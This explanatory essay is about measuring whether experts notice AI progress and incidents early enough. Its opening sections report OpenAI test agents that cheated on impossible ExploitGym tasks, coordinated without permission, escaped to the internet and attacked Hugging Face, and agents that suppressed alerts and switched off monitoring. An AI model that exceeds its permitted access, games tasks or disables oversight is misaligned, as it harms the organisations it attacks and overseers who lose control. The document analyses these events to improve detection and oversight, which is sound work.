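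OpenAI employees had also raised security concerns for years, including with the board, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Most of these concerns were about spies and overly broad access to documents. One more closely related to the July incident was that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change.

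ExploitGym itself provided another clue. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task can succeed only by cheating. No model OpenAI tested had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The ratio between the two groups is

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

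so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI calculated these shares only afterwards, and it isn't always easy to tell an impossible task from a hard one. But repeated failure by every model would have been a good reason to watch those runs more closely.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI blames a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Bonta's view is easier to defend for the weeks after 26 May, when OpenAI's staff had already seen its agents reach the internet and cooperate without permission. Earlier public warnings had been general, but foreseeing the attack now required only expecting more of the behaviour staff had seen.

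### Lawsuits and reporting duties

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, after an investigation and a subpoena. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the cases. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27, about a third at most. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean that it attacked anyone.

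The complaint also says OpenAI claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI's technical report gives more credit to the company's own alert on 19 July, and says the two companies made the connection together the next day.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that in September the company had also adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI still decides what to include.

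The affected organisations may know more than the public. According to Inc. Russia, the state claims that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents, and that most of these cases had not been made public. Some involved personal data about employees.

Bonta is suing under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. California also has a law that makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks. As passed in 2025, it requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so stealing data from Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground.

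Even a broader reporting duty would not have sped up the most important step in July, which was tracing the attack. OpenAI went public a day after it traced the attack, well within the 15-day limit. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make companies discover incidents sooner, and it could give them a reason not to look very hard. Requiring companies to monitor test runs and keep records of them would address the problem more directly, but officials would need enough technical staff to check compliance, and such staff are scarce.

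### Incidents that nobody noticed

The known cases can't show how quickly developers usually notice incidents, because a case enters the table only after someone has noticed it. An average delay calculated from these cases would leave out the longest delays, those of incidents nobody has noticed yet. The known cases were also unusually conspicuous. OpenAI's agents crashed a server and then attacked a company that could detect the intrusion. An agent that copied a few files from a small organisation and stopped might never have been caught.

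The number of possible cases is far larger than the number disclosed. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Most may turn out to be trivial. Companies also find more incidents when they search harder, so a rise in reported incidents since July doesn't necessarily mean that agents are misbehaving more often.

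Recent months will also look better than they were, because some incidents take months to be discovered. If OpenAI's agents had entered another government portal on 1 October and the delay had again been 84 days, that government would not have found out until 24 December.

Agents may also interfere with monitoring. In October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI evidently found out about those cases, but if agents can do this, an absence of alerts is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

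## How can one tell whether expertise is good enough?

Expertise is good enough if experts detect relevant changes early and reliably enough for someone to act on them. The same experts may meet this standard for one decision and be too slow for another. A government that can block a model within days mainly needs to know what the model can do now. Stockpiling medicines may take years, so it also requires forecasts.

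### Early enough and reliable enough

A warning is early enough if

time to notice + time to decide + time to respond < time until the harm

OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. That was too late to prevent the theft, but the finding could still help other organisations check whether agents had entered their systems.

Reliability is harder to judge. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models could seriously help attackers, and that a test flags 9 of those 10 but also 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Half of its 18 warnings would be false. That is good enough to justify another week of testing. Whether it justifies delaying a release depends on the cost of the delay (C), the loss it might prevent (L) and the probability that it prevents that loss (p). Delay is worthwhile if

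p × L > C

If a delay costs $100 million and the possible loss is $10 billion, any probability of loss above 1% justifies the delay, so a government could accept many false alarms. But Mengesha points out that false alarms also erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings allow harm to build up unnoticed.

Officials should choose the standard before they need it, because almost any warning can look adequate in hindsight. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar order in the usual risk management process, where organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk before they analyse the risk.

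### What does a fixed delay cost?

A delay costs more when progress is faster. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then during a delay of t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

During an 18-month delay, the horizon grows about sixfold if it doubles every seven months and about 23-fold if it doubles every four. To keep that growth to sixfold at the faster pace, researchers would have to cut the delay to just over ten months.

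This calculation illustrates the principle and doesn't measure how far behind any one field is. The time horizon is mostly about software tasks, and AI's usefulness in medicine or biology may grow at a different rate. How much the gap caused by an 18-month delay has grown also depends on the scale. It has almost quadrupled in time horizons but not quite doubled in ECI points, from about 12 before April 2024 to about 22 at the later pace of 15 points a year.

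### Seven methods

| Method | What it measures | What it misses | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | Accuracy about later results | Judgement about harm | Choose easy questions or copy a market price |
| Quizzes on current models | Knowledge of the present | Understanding of what the facts imply | Cram, or give very wide ranges |
| Predictions registered before an experiment | Understanding of how AI affects real tasks | Anything nobody can test | Predict vaguely and publicise only the successes |
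| Publication delay | Age of the models in studies | Whether old findings still hold | Add one quick run on a new model |
| Audits of staff, access and computing | Resources | Whether anyone uses them | Relabel staff or count access that companies have only promised |
| Emergency exercises | Whether warnings lead to action | Events the organisers didn't imagine | Rehearse, or pick an easy scenario |
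| Time to detect incidents | Speed of noticing | Incidents nobody notices | Define incidents narrowly or start the clock late |

Every method can mislead when used alone. For example, measured publication delay would fall if every team briefly reran its tests on the newest model and named that model in the abstract, even if nobody learned much from the reruns.

### Why forecasts need a baseline

A forecaster can get a good score by copying someone else. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting, takes half of its questions from prediction platforms and shows forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. (The comparison uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one forecasters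 saw and slightly more accurate, so it is a little harsh.)

A skill score shows how much a forecaster adds to a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

On 57 market questions from 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market had 0.1003, so their skill relative to the market was about 17%. Most of the accuracy that makes 0.083 look excellent by itself was available from the market price.

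For AI progress, the natural baseline is a continuation of the trend. Evaluators should write down which trend they will use before the results are known, because choosing it afterwards would let them make the experts look good or bad. Raw scores also have to stay comparable over time. The superforecasters' published ForecastBench index fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts since July 2024. It fell because changes in the pool of questions had shifted the scale. A government using the index to monitor human forecasters would have seen a false decline in their performance.

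### Quizzes, experiments and fast tests

Of the methods nobody uses, quizzes are probably the easiest to run. Advisers could estimate the best current score on a cybersecurity benchmark, or how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and give a range they are 80% sure contains the answer. Their answers could be checked for accuracy, unlike the self-ratings in Field's survey.

The answer key needs frequent updates and has to specify the kind of task. First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research mathematics problems. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none of them, and reviewers found it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. Someone who answered that open-weight models are four months behind would be right about Epoch AI's general benchmarks but badly wrong about research mathematics.

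First Proof also shows how quickly experts can work. Testing began on 2 October, thirty reviewers graded the solutions on 8 and 9 October, and the results came out on 14 October. This took 12 days, so specialists can judge difficult, open-ended work before the next leading model arrives. But the reviewers only needed to read proofs. A laboratory trial takes longer because people have to learn techniques and cells have to grow.

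Registering predictions before such a trial tests whether specialists understand what AI changes in practice. The forecasts for Active Site's trial revealed an error that a quiz about benchmark scores would not have, since a virologist could know every score and still overestimate what beginners can do. But one trial gives only one result, however many people forecast it, so a fair record would need several experiments, including some that the forecasters' own theories predict will fail.

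### Measuring a country's readiness

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader audit of a whole country, with indicators sorted into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps right after a shock, such as stocks of medical supplies or how widely organisations install security patches. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training cybersecurity staff and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

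These indicators matter for expertise because they help show how much warning a country needs. A country where most organisations fix a software weakness within days needs less warning of a dangerous model than one where repairs take months, so its experts can notice the model later. Gandhi and colleagues similarly suggest that companies could choose stricter safeguards where a country's defences are weak.

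Applying the framework to Australia with public data revealed several things to improve, including medical stockpiles and the cybersecurity workforce, but it didn't show whether Australia was adequately prepared. Nobody has defined an ideal level of resilience, and many of the sources were international rankings, where a country can rank near the top and still be unprepared if most others are worse.

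The data were also patchy. The Global Health Security Index provided detailed figures for biological risks, but no cybersecurity index had useful detail. One suggested measure of the supply of cybersecurity professionals is the number of GitHub users in a country, which would include many students and web designers. Gandhi and colleagues left out loss of control because the concepts needed to assess it are underdeveloped. They call the framework a preliminary input to risk assessment, which seems right. Governments can use it to find gaps, but not yet to judge when they no longer need to worry. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to AI agents and companies' contributions.

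### Exercises and planted incidents

An exercise can reveal a problem that an audit of staff would miss. In June 2026, CAISI had people who understood Claude Fable 5, but they had little influence on the decision to restrict it. A realistic exercise beforehand might have shown that nobody was required to consult them.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could then spot conflicting plans or jobs that nobody has taken on. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

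Other fields already have parts of this. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents. Mengesha thinks AI is harder because its harms cross the usual boundaries, for example when a cyberattack disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. Companies could also undermine the registry by filing plans with triggers so extreme that they never have to act. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, which should help, but it would need the authority to reject useless triggers.

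Planted incidents are a better way to measure detection than real ones, because the organisers know how many there were. Testers could secretly make an agent attempt to leave its sandbox 20 times and count how often the monitors notice. Even if they catch all 20, the 95% upper bound on the share they would miss is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

so a perfect result still leaves room for a serious problem. Planted incidents also have to resemble what real agents do, or staff will learn to recognise the tests.

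### A scorecard for one decision

For example, a government may have to ask a company to delay a model because it could help attackers break into important networks. The scorecard below combines six checks for this case. The thresholds are judgements, but there are reasons for each.

| Check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 20 quiz questions on current models, with 80% ranges | At least 13 ranges contain the answer |
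| 20 forecasts about AI progress | Average error no larger than the trend's, and 6 to 14 results above the median forecast |
| Age of the evidence | Independent results within half a doubling time, now about two months, of the end of training |
| Access | Two independent teams can test the strongest internal model and publish unfavourable findings |
| Surprise exercise | An official with the power to act decides within a week of the warning |
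| 20 planted incidents | Monitors catch all 20, and staff stop each within an hour |

A well-calibrated adviser's ranges would contain the correct answer to 16 quiz questions on average. Such an adviser would fail, by getting fewer than 13, only about 3% of the time, while someone whose ranges are right only half the time would fail about 87% of the time. The quiz should limit how wide the ranges can be, or advisers could pass by saying that every score is between 0% and 100%.

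Experts who can't match the trend add nothing to it on these questions, so officials could use the trend instead, for free. The forecasting threshold has a second part because errors consistently in one direction are more dangerous than random ones. If the forecasts are unbiased, between 6 and 14 results will be above the median forecast about 96% of the time. Both calculations treat the questions as independent, but one breakthrough can affect many benchmarks at once, so failing the threshold in a single year is a reason to look more closely but doesn't settle whether the expertise is good enough.

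During half a doubling time, the time horizon grows by about 41%. METR's uncertainty about a single model is often larger than that, so experts would learn little more from getting results much faster. The limit shortens automatically if progress speeds up. METR's report on Anthropic's unreleased models came out at least 97 days after the oldest of them finished training, which would be too late by this standard.

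Two teams are better than one because they can check each other's work, so they should not share staff or rely on the same tests. If a company provides its model 30 days before release and testing takes two weeks, the one-week limit on the decision leaves about nine days to improve the safeguards. The one-hour limit holds companies to OpenAI's own two 30-minute targets.

The results should not be averaged into one number, because good advisers can't make up for testers who have no access. Suppose a warning has to get through testing, reporting, a decision and a response, and each step works 90% of the time. If failures are independent, all four work only

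0.9^4 ≈ 66%

of the time. Anyone who uses the scorecard should therefore look first at the check with the worst result. The people it assesses should not write the quiz or plant the incidents.

A biological version would need different thresholds. A laboratory trial that takes a year can't meet a two-month limit, but relaxing the limit to fit the trial would hide the delay. It would be better to record that the limit was missed and rely on faster tests, checked against regular trials as METR proposes.

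### Could AI forecasters close the gap?

AI systems have become about as good as the best human forecasters on many questions with short deadlines. They can read far more than a person can, and an agency could ask one the same hundred questions every morning. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI systems would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

In its summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten Pros and a team of the ten best bots performed almost equally well. The Pros led by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson reports as far from significant (p = 0.935). On yes-or-no questions, a lead of that size means the Pros typically gave the eventual outcome a probability about 0.3% higher, in relative terms, than the bots did. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led by 20 points, equivalent to a probability about 22% higher.

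The difference between the teams isn't statistically significant, but the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could be about six points better. Even so, most of last year's gap has closed. Four individual Pros still beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 lost to the Pros by about 12 points per question.

Other contests give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. Some forecasters have changed their minds. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that language models couldn't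 compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer. But the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

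The more important worry for monitoring AI is that many systems may rely on market prices. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without a market price, barely above the 50 they would get by answering 50% every time. With the price they scored 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. The best systems may rely less on prices, since they have search tools that these models lack. FutureSearch's AI has made money by betting against markets, though a 6% gain over a few months is weak evidence of skill. Many questions about dangerous capabilities have no market price to copy, and a government would most need help with those questions.

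Governments also need conditional forecasts, such as how the risk of a cyberattack would change if they delayed a model. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes one of the strongest earlier systems, covers only unconditional yes-or-no questions and says that conditional ones need significant further work. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Companies that pause training may report more incidents afterwards, because they paused in response to a problem and then looked harder for incidents. An official who saw a correct forecast of this increase could wrongly conclude that pauses cause incidents.

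Nobody can yet check how well AI systems forecast long-range questions. Tournament questions usually resolve within months, so a good record on them is weak evidence of how well a system can estimate the risk of a catastrophe in 2035. Developers can give a system old data and ask it to predict what has since happened, but they have to make sure it didn't learn the outcome in training.

AI news is also hard to use well. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that adding news improved language models' forecasts in some fields and worsened them in others. The models sometimes gave rumours too much weight, overreacted to recent events or drifted from the question's definition. All of these errors are easy to make on questions about whether a company has reached "AGI".

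Matching superforecasters is also less impressive for an AI forecaster on questions about AI than on most subjects, because superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. An agency should therefore score AI forecasters separately on AI questions, using the same trend baseline it uses for human forecasters. Until they have such a record, AI forecasters are more useful for flagging changes that a person should check. If a system's forecast for a cyber benchmark suddenly jumps, a person can find out why, and a false alarm takes an hour or two to check. This would help an agency notice public evidence that nobody has had time to read, but it wouldn't reveal what a company's unreleased models can do unless the AI forecaster had access to them.
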